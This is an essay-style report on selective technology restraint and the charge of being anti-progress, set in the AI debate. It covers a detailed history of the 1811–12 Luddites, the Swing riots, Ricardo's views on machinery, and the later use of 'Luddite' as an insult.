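# Selective technology restraint and the charge of being anti-progress

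## What selective restraint is, and what the charge says

Some people welcome most new technology but want to stop or slow one particular kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are an example. On the book's website, they say that they are not anti-technology and that they publicly support nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them), the augmentation of human intelligence, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. Going further than many enthusiasts would, they also think London's industrialisation was worth it, even though the coal the city burned gave many people lung cancer. But they want nobody to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly every mental task.

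Their position is a case of selective restraint, which means restricting, delaying or giving up a named technology or use while endorsing others. People who take such a position are often called enemies of progress, whatever they think about vaccines or reactors. The anti-progress charge is the claim that opposing a particular technology amounts to opposing technological progress. The usual comparison is with the Luddites, English textile workers who broke certain machines in the 1810s. In 2026, the investor David Friedberg called the fear that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea" (Michigan Public, *Get with the times*, 2026).

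### Where the boundaries lie

In *Paths Untaken*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2022) uses "restraint" only for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, and treats delay separately. In this report, selective restraint includes both, because people who campaign for a ten-year moratorium face much the same charge as people who campaign for a permanent ban.

General opposition to technology, by contrast, rests on something that most technologies share. In *To Race or to Rein*, James Magnus-Johnston cites the French thinker Jacques Ellul for a critique of this kind, aimed at a whole culture of mechanical efficiency rather than any single device. Someone who accepts that critique has little reason to exempt solar panels. The Amish are selective, though they can look like general opponents. Magnus-Johnston describes communities that consider how each tool will affect the family and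 mutual aid. Some groups refuse the car because private mobility scatters people who depend on living close together, and some keep a telephone in a shed at the end of the lane. This is a mild form of selective restraint because the Amish restrict only themselves, whereas most campaigns that draw the anti-progress charge want to restrict everyone.

Ordinary safety regulation is based on the assumption that a product will go ahead, and sets conditions on how. Jason Crawford of Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes technological and economic advance, approves of much of it. In a discussion with his readers, he praised the containment structures and other engineering that helped prevent casualties at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He criticises the approval system for reactors, which gave regulators no incentive to balance costs against benefits. For AI, he wants effective safety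 engineering and no pause.

In practice, regulation and restraint can be hard to tell apart. A regulator who sets a test that no design can pass has in effect banned the technology. Katja Grace notes in *We can prevent progress*, an essay on the AI debate, that people seldom think of the drug industry as slowed down, perhaps because they are used to its pace, or because the slowness is only a side effect of making drugs safe. Intention is a fair guide to the difference. A drug regulator wants a medicine on sale once it passes, whereas an advocate of restraint wants the technology not to arrive, at least for now. A demand to halt AI until its makers can show it is safe is a borderline case, but it counts as restraint as long as nobody knows how to meet the condition.

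Objections to a machine's ownership are easy to confuse with objections to the machine itself. Karl Marx, quoted by Magnus-Johnston, thought workers had to learn "to distinguish between machinery and its employment by capital". One test is whether the objection would remain if the machine changed owners. A weaver who would gladly run the same loom in a cooperative is disputing property and wages. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, would object to superintelligence no matter who owned it.

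### Four claims inside one charge

People who make the anti-progress charge may be making any of four claims, which concern inconsistency, spillover, scope and motive. A good answer to one can fail to answer another. All four appear in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in 2023.

The claim of inconsistency is that the objector's reasons would condemn every technology, including the ones the objector likes. Andreessen directs it at the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a possible harm before scientists have established whether it is real. He writes that the principle "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire." Max More had made the same argument in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), writing that the precautionary principle would have ruled out chlorinated water, electricity,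 X-rays, and travel beyond walking distance.

The strength of this objection depends on how the precautionary principle is worded. More himself sets out several versions. The strictest would permit no new technology until someone proves that it will do no harm, a test electricity plainly fails. The Rio Declaration of 1992 covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage, and asks only for cost-effective measures. More considers every version skewed against progress, but it is much less obvious that the Rio wording would have kept X-rays out of hospitals. The way to answer the claim, then, is to state a rule and test it on the technologies one endorses. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a rule based on who bears the risk, which distinguishes between risking your own life, your customers' lives, bystanders' lives and the whole species. Their rule allows London's use of coal, which did not endanger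 the species. A critic who doubts that AI could endanger the species can still reject their conclusion, but that critic is disputing a fact about AI, not showing that their position is inconsistent.

The spillover charge is that restricting one technology holds back many others. Because it concerns consequences, it can apply even to someone whose objections are perfectly consistent. It has most force when the restricted technology is a general-purpose one, such as electricity, on which progress in many other fields comes to depend. Matthew Barnett, in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, grants that advocates of an AI pause often describe themselves as pro-technology with a single exception. But he expects AI that can replace human labour to raise economic growth at least tenfold, and so to become the source of nearly all of it. Stopping AI would then be "like halting technology itself",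 much as a pause on electricity in 1880 would have been. Andreessen calls the deaths that a held-back AI would have prevented a form of murder. These arguments don't apply to every technology. A ban on cloning human beings, for example, leaves most of engineering and medicine unaffected. Whether spillover is a serious objection has to be judged for each technology, by looking at what else depends on it.

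The claim about scope is that a restriction will be extended or followed by another. This differs from spillover, where the law stays the same but its effects spread. Andreessen's example is nuclear power. He holds that the ideas that "effectively outlawed fission" will next be used against fusion, which no power station uses yet. A related fear is that political debate loses nuance, so that even a careful case against one technology adds to a general mood of prohibition. Even a well-aimed restriction looks like a dangerous precedent to people who think progress is precarious. A participant in Asterisk's *The EA-Progress Studies War Is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue* contrasted the progress community with effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Effective altruists, the participant said, tend to see progress as almost unstoppable, while the progress community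 sees it as fragile and in constant need of protection. Objectors cannot answer the fear that restrictions will spread by stating their principles, because they will not be the ones administering the law in twenty years. The evidence has to come from what earlier restrictions did.

The remaining part of the charge concerns motive, the suspicion that the objector dislikes technology and has found a respectable excuse. Andreessen attributes the objections to "ressentiment", a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage, and treats existential risk, sustainability and tech ethics as names for one sixty-year campaign against technology and against life. The computer scientist Andrew Ng distinguishes between objectors in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). He respects people who sincerely fear human extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to an "anti-AI coalition"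 whose members, he says, poll the public to find whichever message will turn it against AI, and to companies that talk up danger to hinder competitors who give their software away.

A bad motive does not make an argument wrong, and a restriction may be wise even if half its supporters are acting in bad faith. But motive helps predict how far someone's demands will go, since a person who dislikes technology as such will probably make another demand once the first succeeds. People's motives are easier to judge from what they did and supported when nobody was accusing them of anything. *Conflicted on AI Politics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who left a job to work on one of the dangers that AI makes worse, and who still claims to be "temperamentally and culturally on the side of better technology". A hostile reader will discount that claim if it is the only evidence,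 but will find a record of building things harder to dismiss.

### Two meanings of "progress"

All four claims lean on a word with two senses. Grace's essay starts from the slogan "We can't prevent progress", which people use against proposals to slow AI. In ordinary speech, she points out, progress means things getting better. In the slogan it stands for growth in technical understanding and tools. Someone who runs the two together can describe a new capability and collect the approval that belongs to an improvement, and the opponent then seems to be against improvement before anyone has asked whether this capability would improve anything. Grace denies the slogan in both senses. People have stopped things getting better at least since the collapse of the Bronze Age civilisations, and regulation slows technical work all the time. (Whether any technology is truly inevitable is a separate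 dispute.)

The two meanings were not always so close. According to *Leo Marx on the Sources of our Technological Pessimism* (The Frailest Thing, 2011), the historian argued that people had earlier valued technology as a means to a "just, republican society", but by the late nineteenth century had come to treat its advance as progress in itself. This view has critics well outside the AI debate. In his encyclical of May 2026, quoted in *Magnifica Humanitas Encyclical on Human Intelligence* (BizNewsAsia, 2026), Pope Leo XIV warned that technical development without ethical and social progress may bring "'having more' without 'being more'".

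Grace is right about the words, but it's unclear how much follows from that, because capability and improvement often increase together, as some of her own examples show. Her list of technologies that people have slowed or stopped includes human cloning, geoengineering, some early work on recombinant DNA, and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that by her figure kills 500,000 people a year. US regulators, she writes, barred human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She offers the case as proof that technology can be slowed, but it also suggests that slowing a technology can prevent progress in the ordinary sense, which is the one that matters.

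Accelerationists, who hold that technology, and AI in particular, should advance as fast as possible, can therefore grant the distinction and press the charge anyway. Andreessen supports his assumption that capability is improvement with an argument about growth. He says growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology, and that technology is the only lasting source because populations are levelling off or shrinking and resources are limited. He also lists problems that technology has solved, including famine, darkness and epidemics. Much of this is common ground. Slow Boring's *The techno-optimist's fallacy*, a critique of this outlook, concedes that the United States, Sweden, Japan, Slovakia, Chile and Indonesia are all far better places to live than anywhere was for most of human history, and that better technology is the reason. Accelerationists conclude that if capability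 has been the main source of improvement so far, anyone who wants to hold some of it back should have to prove the case. More's principle includes this burden of proof, while the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, a well-known statement of the precautionary principle, places the burden on the proponent of the new activity.

The historical record justifies a presumption in technology's favour, but one that evidence can overturn. Technology can be good on average even if some technologies are very bad. The record also includes a great deal of restraint, such as drug trials, weapons treaties and abandoned military projects, so it does not show how technology fares when left alone. More allows for exceptions. He would consider proportionate restrictions where a harm is both severe and reasonably probable, and he ranks irreversible harms above temporary ones. He also wants those who restrict a technology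 to count the benefits they forgo and the risks of whatever people will use instead, and to set a point at which to review the decision. An advocate of selective restraint could accept all of these terms and try to meet them. Where the burden of proof lies matters most when evidence is thin, as it usually is for a technology that does not exist yet.

### What to ask of a case

The general arguments are limited, and past campaigns can supply some of what they lack. We can compare these campaigns by asking what the objectors opposed, what they accepted, what rule they used to tell the two apart, how supporters and critics received them, and what happened afterwards.

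The question of what happened is easy to get wrong. Maas warns that people tend to underestimate how often restraint has occurred, because technologies nobody built end up obscure. He also finds that governments have dropped projects out of concern about risk or because of treaty commitments, but also because of cost, doubts about feasibility, or bureaucratic infighting. So when a technology stalled after a protest, the protest may not have been the cause.

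Three terms help in judging the answers.

*Consistency* means that a stated rule applies to the restricted technology but not to the endorsed ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's rule about gambling with the species is consistent if superintelligence carries that risk and nuclear energy does not.

*Durability* means that a restriction keeps its scope over time, neither spreading to other technologies nor collapsing. In one of Maas's cases, treaties helped end the military weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, while civilian cloud seeding continued.

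When a technology is held back, people use something else instead, which may be better or worse. This is *substitution*. Ng argues that exaggerated fear of nuclear power kept countries burning dirtier fuels, causing millions of early deaths from air pollution.

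## The Luddites of 1811–12: which machines they broke and which they left

The Luddites worked in several trades in the Midlands and North, and used machines themselves. They chose their targets most carefully in Nottinghamshire, where the attacks began among the framework knitters, who made stockings on machines called frames.

### How the stocking trade worked

Merchants called hosiers ran the stocking trade without factories. They gave out work to knitters, most of them in the villages around Nottingham, paid a set rate for each piece, and sold the finished stockings. Knitting frames were complicated and expensive, so few knitters owned one. Most rented, and owed the rent every week whether or not they had work. When a hosier cut the piece rate, the rent stayed the same, so the whole loss came out of what the knitter had to live on. But the hosiers were vulnerable too, because their frames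 stood in cottages and workshops scattered over miles of countryside, where they were easy to attack.

*Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) describes three pressures on the knitters by 1811. Falling demand was pushing down piece rates. During an earlier boom, people from outside the trade had bought frames to rent out, which drew in extra workers. Some hosiers had also begun to use wide frames to make a cheaper kind of stocking.

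A knitter made an ordinary "full-wrought" stocking in one piece, as a tube. A wide frame produced a flat sheet of fabric, from which a worker could cut stocking shapes and sew them up the back to make what the trade called "cut-ups". Cut-ups took much less skill to make, so hosiers could give the work to women, or to apprentices with little training. The knitters said that cut-ups were shoddy and gave the whole trade a bad name. They did not object to the wide frame itself, which the trade had long used for pantaloons and other goods without dispute.

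War and bad harvests made conditions worse for textile workers. Britain's Orders in Council, trade restrictions aimed at Napoleon, led the United States to close its ports to British ships in 1809, and food prices rose after poor harvests in 1810 and 1811. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, argues that machines were not the main threat to textile workers in these years, but were the part of the problem that workers could most easily reach.

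### Wide frames and ordinary frames

The first attacks did little damage. Early in 1811, knitters went into workshops in the village of Arnold and took the jack-wires out of frames that were making cut-ups. A frame could not work without these parts, but its owner could put them back. The hosiers who made cut-ups would not compromise. On 11 March, knitters from the villages marched into Nottingham to tell their employers about their hardship, and left quietly when the magistrates called out troops. Later that day a large crowd gathered at Arnold and broke fifty frames.

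More attacks followed, and on 26 March a public meeting of hosiers condemned the violence but recommended that the trade pay the old prices for full-fashioned work. That agreement lasted through the summer. In the autumn, trade worsened, more hosiers turned to wide frames, and threatening letters began to arrive from "Ned Ludd". According to local legend, Ludd was an apprentice who was told to "square his needles" (adjust his frame) and flattened the works with a hammer.

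One of these letters probably went to Edward Hollingworth of Bulwell. On the night of 10 November a party of men attacked his house. The defenders drove them off with gunfire and killed one of them, but the rest regrouped and forced their way in. They smashed all the wide frames and, in revenge, all the household furniture, but left the standard frames alone.

The knitters justified this choice by the charter that Charles II had granted to the Framework Knitters' Company, which they read as allowing only full-wrought stockings. The charter also provided for the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles". In January 1812 a declaration from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest" cited this power and promised to uphold it. The breakers could therefore present themselves as enforcing an old law that the hosiers were ignoring. Their rule condemned the cut-up stocking but not the frame that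 made it or that frame's other products.

People at the time disagreed about whether the breakers objected to the frames because they were new. The Nottingham Review wrote in December 1811 that they attacked frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods made on them were worthless and deceptive. The Duke of Newcastle told the Home Secretary that manufacturers had a new machine that let them employ women in place of men. If Randall is right that wide frames had been in use for years, the Duke was wrong to call the machine new. But he had noticed what the complaints about quality left out, that cut-ups were a threat partly because almost anyone could make them.

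### Two kinds of machine-breaking

The knitters' demands covered pay as well as quality. A letter to George Rowbottom, a hosier at Eastwood, ordered him to give out no work unless it was "full fashion full price and proper size". In a Luddite song, the General's anger is confined to wide frames "and to those that old prices abate". By late November 1811, the breakers were also smashing frames on which knitters worked at reduced rates, and in some cases frames that women worked, even if these were ordinary frames that made good stockings.

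Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, distinguishes two kinds of machine-breaking. In one, workers have no special hostility to the machine and break it to pressure an employer, a practice he calls "collective bargaining by riot". It suited trades whose workers were too scattered to picket and too poor to build a strike fund. English weavers and miners had used it for a century, and they destroyed cloth, wool and haystacks as readily as machines. In the other kind, workers object to a new machine because it saves labour. Hobsbawm places the Midland Luddites in the bargaining group and holds that new machinery was not their target at all.

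His account fits the attacks on frames worked at low rates better than it fits the raid on Hollingworth's house. The raiders had just seen one of their own side killed, and if they had only wanted to hurt a hosier, they would have done more damage by breaking every frame in the building. They spared the standard frames, which suggests that they also cared which machines the trade used. Both motives can fit a single rule against anything that undercut the customary price and standard of the trade. The rule was fairly consistent, but it protected a group of skilled workers, and under it cheaper labour, including women's labour, counted as an offence in itself.

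Hobsbawm's best example of selection comes from a generation earlier, in the Lancashire riots of 1778–80, when crowds spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. Both sizes did the same job, but the rioters objected to the factory and the loss of independence that came from working under a capitalist's roof. Hobsbawm warns against reading too much economic theory into this, but he finds a similar pattern in other trades, where workers accepted machines that did not change their position. Printers made little trouble over power presses after 1815, and coal miners put up no important resistance to new methods that left the hewer's place unchanged.

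### Yorkshire and Lancashire

When machine-breaking spread to Yorkshire in early 1812, the croppers there objected to the shearing frame itself. They finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. The frame did the same work with less skill, though Binfield notes that it could not match the quality of hand-cropped cloth. The knitters could tolerate a wide frame that made pantaloons, but any use of the shearing frame harmed the croppers because cropping was their entire trade.

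They still opposed one kind of machine, not machinery in general. At Honley, James Brook had taken his new shearing frame apart for fear of an attack. The Luddites smashed it anyway but left all his other shears undamaged. Other raiders were less careful, destroying thirty pairs of shears at Francis Vickermann's workshops in Huddersfield and cutting up eighteen pieces of fine machine-dressed cloth in Leeds.

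By early April, most of the small master dressers had taken down their frames or had them smashed. The large mills kept theirs, and their lower costs put pressure on every small master who had given up the machine. That month a large party attacked William Cartwright's fortified mill at Rawfolds, where Cartwright and a guard of soldiers fatally shot two of them. Some of the croppers then began to target the owners instead of the machines. Gunmen shot at Cartwright and missed. Later in April, George Mellor and others killed William Horsfall, a mill owner who had invested heavily in cloth-dressing machinery and was openly contemptuous of the croppers. Raids for weapons largely replaced attacks on machines, and the authorities executed Mellor in January 1813. Randall argues that the croppers turned to murder because they could frighten the small firms out of using the machine, but that was no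 use while the large firms kept it.

In Lancashire and Cheshire the main target was the steam-powered loom, which threatened handloom weaving in the home. A letter signed "General Justice", sent to the Stockport manufacturer Thomas Garside, threatened to destroy the steam looms and the dressing machines that prepared yarn for them, whoever owned them ("Let Who Will be the Owners"). But the writers held off burning the factory, at least for a week, because other masters who had done nothing wrong rented parts of the building.

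Much of the violence in the region was less discriminating. Attacks on looms were mixed with food riots and political protest, and crowds wrecked the homes of manufacturers and their employees. At Middleton, gunfire from Daniel Burton's mill killed five people, and the crowd returned the next day and destroyed Burton's house. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms. The name "Luddite" covers all of this. The Nottingham knitters can fairly be described as objecting to one use of one frame, but that description does not fit the crowd at Westhoughton.

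### Neighbours, newspapers and soldiers

The breakers had strong local support. Nottingham's corporation set up a secret committee with some £2,000 for rewards, and got almost nothing for it. Hobsbawm writes that nobody denounced a single Luddite in Nottinghamshire, though plenty of small masters must have known who had broken their frames. George Coldham, the town clerk, who opposed the movement, complained that he could hardly find a knitter who was not "heart and soul" committed to it. He also thought the Luddites had become shrewd about choosing unpopular victims. In Yorkshire too, the authorities met with silence. Neither of the men who died after the attack on Rawfolds worked in the wool trade.

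Respectable opinion was divided. Several correspondents blamed the hosiers. Thomas Becher wanted Parliament to fix a table of frame rents, which would have left every machine in place and discouraged people from buying frames as a speculation. The Times called the disorders disgraceful, but in the same article urged the manufacturers to meet and consider what the workmen were asking for. The Nottingham Journal was sympathetic, but by February 1812 it was calling the situation "little short of a rebellion". Opinion hardened further once people were being shot. The Leeds Mercury called the attempts to murder employers foreign to English feeling, and the Leeds Intelligencer suspected that the riots concealed a larger conspiracy.

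The government took a similar view and sent soldiers. Hobsbawm puts the force at 12,000, more than Wellington had taken to the Peninsula in 1808. Randall cites an estimate that local militias may have brought the total to 35,000. Magistrates ran spies, and some probably tortured suspects.

In February 1812 ministers also proposed the death penalty for frame-breaking. The existing penalty was up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, which everyone agreed had not worked. Coldham, who also wanted the attacks stopped, warned the Home Office that the change would backfire because his informants would not give evidence that might hang a man. In the House of Lords, Byron asked, "Is there not blood enough in your penal code?" His satirical poem *An Ode to the Framers of the Frame Bill* has the line "Men are more easily made than machinery". According to Hansard, Earl Grosvenor argued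 that the bill would only make cunning people more cunning, and that the way to prevent outrages was to reform abuses.

The bill became law in March but failed as a tool of prosecution, much as Coldham had predicted. The men convicted at the Nottinghamshire assizes that month had committed their offences before it passed, so the court tried them under the old law and transported five. Randall nonetheless thinks the threat of hanging and the extra troops changed the mood in the Midlands, where an uneasy quiet followed.

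### The knitters' bill

Force and agreements had failed, so the knitters now sought a law. Their earlier agreements with the hosiers had all failed because some hosiers signed and paid the agreed prices, while others ignored them and could sell more cheaply. A law would bind every hosier. Led by Gravener Henson, the knitters formed a committee, lobbied at Westminster, and in April collected more than 10,000 signatures within days for a petition against "frauds and abuses" in the trade.

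The resulting bill would have banned the kind of stockings the knitters thought fraudulent and regulated how hosiers paid for work. A select committee heard the hosiers' objections. One hosier, John Parker of Nottingham, admitted that he did not expect the regulations to affect his business, according to the history site Luddite Bicentenary (2012), but he opposed them because he objected to constraints on any business. Henson was confident and wrote that the knitters had to contend only with "Dr Smith's Disciples", meaning followers of the free-trade economist Adam Smith.

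On 24 July 1812, the House of Lords rejected the already weakened Framework-knitters Bill in one afternoon, in a debate reprinted in Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012). The Earl of Lauderdale said that a minimum wage would hurt the workers, because in slack times masters would dismiss them rather than pay it. He was even more scornful of the ban on cut-ups, which were in great demand at home and abroad. By the same reasoning, he said, Parliament could forbid worsted stockings on the theory that everyone would then buy silk. The Earl of Liverpool, who had become prime minister in June, said that if Parliament accepted the principle, he did not know "where they were to stop" until commerce was ruined. He added that Britain owed its commercial superiority to machinery.

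This was an early form of the anti-progress charge, and Liverpool directed it at a lawful bill about the quality of stockings. His fear that the restriction would spread had some force, since other trades would certainly have noticed if the knitters had won. But a law from the reign of Edward VI had banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on woollen cloth before cropping, and it did not lead to a general ban on textile machinery in the two and a half centuries before Parliament repealed the old regulations in 1809. The ban was not well observed either, as mill owners in Yorkshire were using gig mills widely some years before the repeal.

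Lauderdale and Lord Holland spoke against the knitters' bill, though both had opposed the death penalty for frame-breaking a few months before. Lauderdale had signed a formal protest, printed in Hansard, which condemned the "wanton cruelty" of hanging men for acts that harmed them more than anyone else. They thought the knitters were suffering and the government was brutal, but they also thought the knitters were wrong about economics. The Luddites had public sympathy, but it did not lead Parliament to support the rule they wanted.

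The knitters' supporters tried again in 1819. Hansard's *Frame Work Knitters Bill* reports an objection from an MP named Hume, who said that a ban on cheap hosiery would put more than 3,000 people out of work. He suggested that if Parliament wanted to encourage better stockings, the law could require a mark on them. The knitters had always argued both that cut-ups deceived buyers and that they lowered wages. A mark would solve the first problem without a ban, but it would help wages only as far as buyers were willing to pay more for the better stocking, and many plainly were not.

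### What the attacks achieved

The attacks won concessions, though most were partial or short-lived. The hosiers returned to the old prices in March 1811, two weeks after the attack at Arnold. That November, hosiers met and moved prices closer to what the knitters wanted, and some firms added sixpence a pair for black silk hose. In thanks, the knitters published the names of the firms that had signed, so the frame-breakers also knew whose property to leave alone. These gains lasted only as long as other hosiers kept to the bargain. Binfield lists "some wage and usage concessions" among the reasons the movement ended, along with cheaper food, the repeal of the Orders in Council, and the soldiers and spies. Frame-breaking returned to the Midlands in 1814 and again in 1816.

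In the other regions, the machines that survived were mostly in large, well-defended mills. Burton's firm at Middleton gave up its power looms, reportedly because insurers would not cover the losses, but other manufacturers made no concessions. Machine-breaking may have delayed the use of machines for longer elsewhere. Hobsbawm cites an 1816 petition according to which Trowbridge, in Wiltshire, had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war. He attributes the delay to the violence of the Wiltshire shearmen in 1802.

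His most successful case is the Swing riots of 1830, when farm labourers in southern and eastern England attacked threshing machines. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. To test how far the machines caused the riots, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, located threshing machines from newspaper advertisements and farming surveys and compared their locations with those of more than 3,000 incidents. About 26 per cent of parishes with a recorded machine had a riot, against 14 per cent of the others.

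That gap alone does not prove that the machines caused the riots. Farmers who expected trouble might have avoided buying one, and the advertisements missed most of the machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which affected where machines were used but had nothing to do with the labourers' mood. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably, and British farmers preferred to grow it on light soil, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines. They also had fewer riots in 1830–32, though soil type had made no clear difference to unrest before then. By this method, each extra recorded machine led to more than six additional riots. The figure for each actual machine is probably much lower, because for every machine in the records there were several that nobody advertised. The link between machines and riots was also weaker in parishes near manufacturing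 towns, where labourers who lost their winter work could look for work elsewhere.

Hobsbawm writes that the labourers soon lost the wage increases they had won, but that threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2017), an earlier version of the economists' study, found that the adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The 2020 article leaves this finding out, so the finding deserves less weight than the rest. If it is right, the effect went beyond threshing machines, which is the kind of spillover that critics of restraint worry about. It is also hard to say who was holding the machines back, because some farmers had put theirs out in the open for the rioters to destroy, and a number of magistrates had recommended that farmers stop using them. Hobsbawm says that nobody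 can separate the effect of the labourers' violence from that of their employers' reluctance.

### The economic case, and Ricardo's concession

The economic case against the Luddites is strong on several points. Cheap stockings benefited people who could not afford good ones, and making them employed people whom the skilled knitters wanted to keep out of the trade. Banning them would also have put exports at risk during a trade war. Much of the knitters' distress came from lost markets and expensive food, which breaking frames could not fix.

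The further claim that machinery benefits workers as well as everyone else is weaker than Liverpool's generation supposed. Hobsbawm notes that David Ricardo, the leading economist of the period after Smith, thought workers' hostility to machines was well founded. Ricardo had once believed that machinery was good for all classes, but in 1821 he added a chapter to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to say that he had been mistaken.

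He explained why with an example. A capitalist has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 a year supporting workers, who produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. The capitalist consumes the £2,000 profit and spends £13,000 on labour again the next year. Suppose half the workers spend one year building a machine. At the end of that year, the capitalist owns a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 from the goods, which leaves only £5,500 to employ people. He is no poorer, but the fund that pays wages has fallen by more than half, and many of his workers have lost their jobs.

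Ricardo thought that the higher profits from machinery would in time lead to more saving and more employment, and that machines arrive gradually. This weakens the conclusion but doesn't overturn it, because a knitter who could not pay the rent in 1812 gained nothing from employment that might appear ten years later. But Ricardo did not recommend restricting machines. He argued that if one country discouraged them, its capitalists would take their money abroad, where it would employ nobody at home, while machines would only reduce the demand for labour.

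## How "Luddite" became an insult, and who has tried to reclaim it

Ricardo's change of mind did little to improve the machine-breakers' reputation. "Luddite" now suggests a blind hostility to technology, a meaning Randall blames on "Victorian industrial triumphalism". The attitude may well have come from there, but the word acquired this meaning much later.

### Ure, Engels and Marx

Andrew Ure, who praised the factory system in the 1830s, is an early example of the attitude. Marx quotes him at length in *Capital Volume One*. Ure welcomed the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that needed fewer skilled men, as proof that once capital enlists science, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility". He thought workers who resisted held "erroneous views" and were tormenting themselves. Marx points out that Ure contradicted himself about the effect of their resistance. Ure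 warned workers that strikes made the machines come faster, but a few pages earlier he had said that the factory system would have grown faster without the unrest.

Marx and Friedrich Engels had no sympathy for factory owners, but they also thought machine-breaking was a mistake. In *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Engels described workers' revolt as moving in phases from theft to attacks on machinery and then to trade unions, which spread quickly after Parliament legalised them in 1824. He complained that machine-breaking was local, that the owners brought in the machines anyway, and that it opposed "one feature only of our present social arrangements". Such a narrow aim can make a campaign look moderate, but Engels, as a revolutionary, considered it a weakness.

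The *Communist Manifesto* (1848) added that workers at this stage wanted to bring back "the vanished status of the workman of the Middle Ages", a line Gyges quotes in *Against the Luddites*.

Marx's remark about machinery and its employment by capital comes from his account of the Luddites in *Capital*. His history is loose, since he blames the movement chiefly on the power loom, which was not a target in Nottinghamshire. The same chapter contains an early reply to the anti-progress charge. Marx complained that economists treated anyone who described the harm machinery did under capitalism as an opponent of all machinery, and so as "an enemy of social progress". He compared these economists to Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, and imagined Sikes telling a jury that the knife was to blame for the cut throat, and that abolishing knives would mean giving up surgery and returning to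 barbarism.

The joke is a good answer on behalf of people who object to how someone uses a machine, but it doesn't help those who think nobody should build it.

### When the word became general

The entry *Luddite* (2025) on the etymology website Wordorigins traces the word to a report in *The Times* of 30 January 1812. For more than a century afterwards the word was rare and referred only to the historical machine-breakers. In the entry's earliest example of the general sense, from the *Houston Chronicle* of 15 February 1947, the columnist George Sokolsky denied that the word applied to him. He wrote that he was "not suggesting that we assume a Luddite attitude toward atomic energy", and then asked for more regard for the social consequences of new devices.

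The etymologies collected by Quword date the modern sense later, to the 1960s, with one specifying "at least 1961". Someone may yet find an example older than Sokolsky's. The word became common only after he used it. The Wordorigins entry cites a 300-fold rise between 1960 and 2000 in Google's database of scanned books, but warns that the database is full of errors and that the exact figure may be wrong, though the trend is probably right. The technology site Motherboard also dates the boom to the 1960s, when computers were beginning to spread. In 1995, *Computerworld* warned readers that "if you're not careful, you might be labeled a Luddite".

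These dates complicate a popular account of the insult. The journalist Brian Merchant told Michigan Public that prosecutors portrayed the Luddites as misguided vandals, and that elites and business interests "very quickly" found the terminology useful. The image of Luddites as foolish machine-breakers may well date from the trials, but if businessmen had used "Luddite" as a general insult throughout the nineteenth century, searches of old newspapers should have found examples from long before 1947.

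The best-known early use comes from C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a scientist. In *The Two Cultures*, a lecture at Cambridge, Snow (1959) argued that scientists and literary intellectuals had almost stopped communicating. In the part later reprinted as *Intellectuals as natural Luddites* (2012), he said that intellectuals outside science had never tried, wanted or been able to understand the industrial revolution, and that literary intellectuals in particular were "natural Luddites". He was describing a temperament, not accusing them of breaking machines or even of objecting to a particular one. He said that scientists had "the future in their bones", while the traditional culture wished the future did not exist.

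Snow also made the word a moral accusation. He said that most people in the world were underfed and died early, and that anyone absorbed in the tragedy of individual life was tempted to "let the others go without a meal". Pynchon (1984) writes in *Is It O.K. to Be a Luddite?* that the lecture was originally meant to cover technology's role in developing what people would soon call the third world. Andreessen makes a harsher version of the same accusation when he claims that slowing AI is a form of murder.

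### The Luddite Awards

In January 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, announced its first annual Luddite Awards, for those who had done the most "to smash the engines of innovation" (ITIF, 2015). The public voted for the worst nominee. HuffPost's *Anti-Tesla States Jabbed With Luddite 'Award'* reported that the first winners were Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas. Under pressure from car dealers' associations, these states had stopped Tesla from selling its electric cars directly to buyers.

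The next year's award went to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", with 27 per cent of the vote. ITIF (2016) named the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, among the people responsible, although it had sided with Musk against the car dealers in the first award. ITIF published the nominations on 21 December 2015, the day another of Musk's companies, SpaceX, launched a rocket and landed it safely.

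The other nominees in ITIF's list for 2015 had little in common. They included campaigners against autonomous weapons and genetically modified food, states that limited automatic number-plate readers, and the paper industry, which opposed electronic labelling. Some wanted to protect their profits, and others were worried about privacy or safety. All of them fit ITIF's definition of a Luddite, which Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite' for comparing artificial intelligence* (2015) gives as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". That definition includes someone who builds rockets and electric cars but wants to hold back one other technology. A critic at boundary 2 online wrote that the awards stretched the word to cover anyone who "even mildly opposes any technological innovation".

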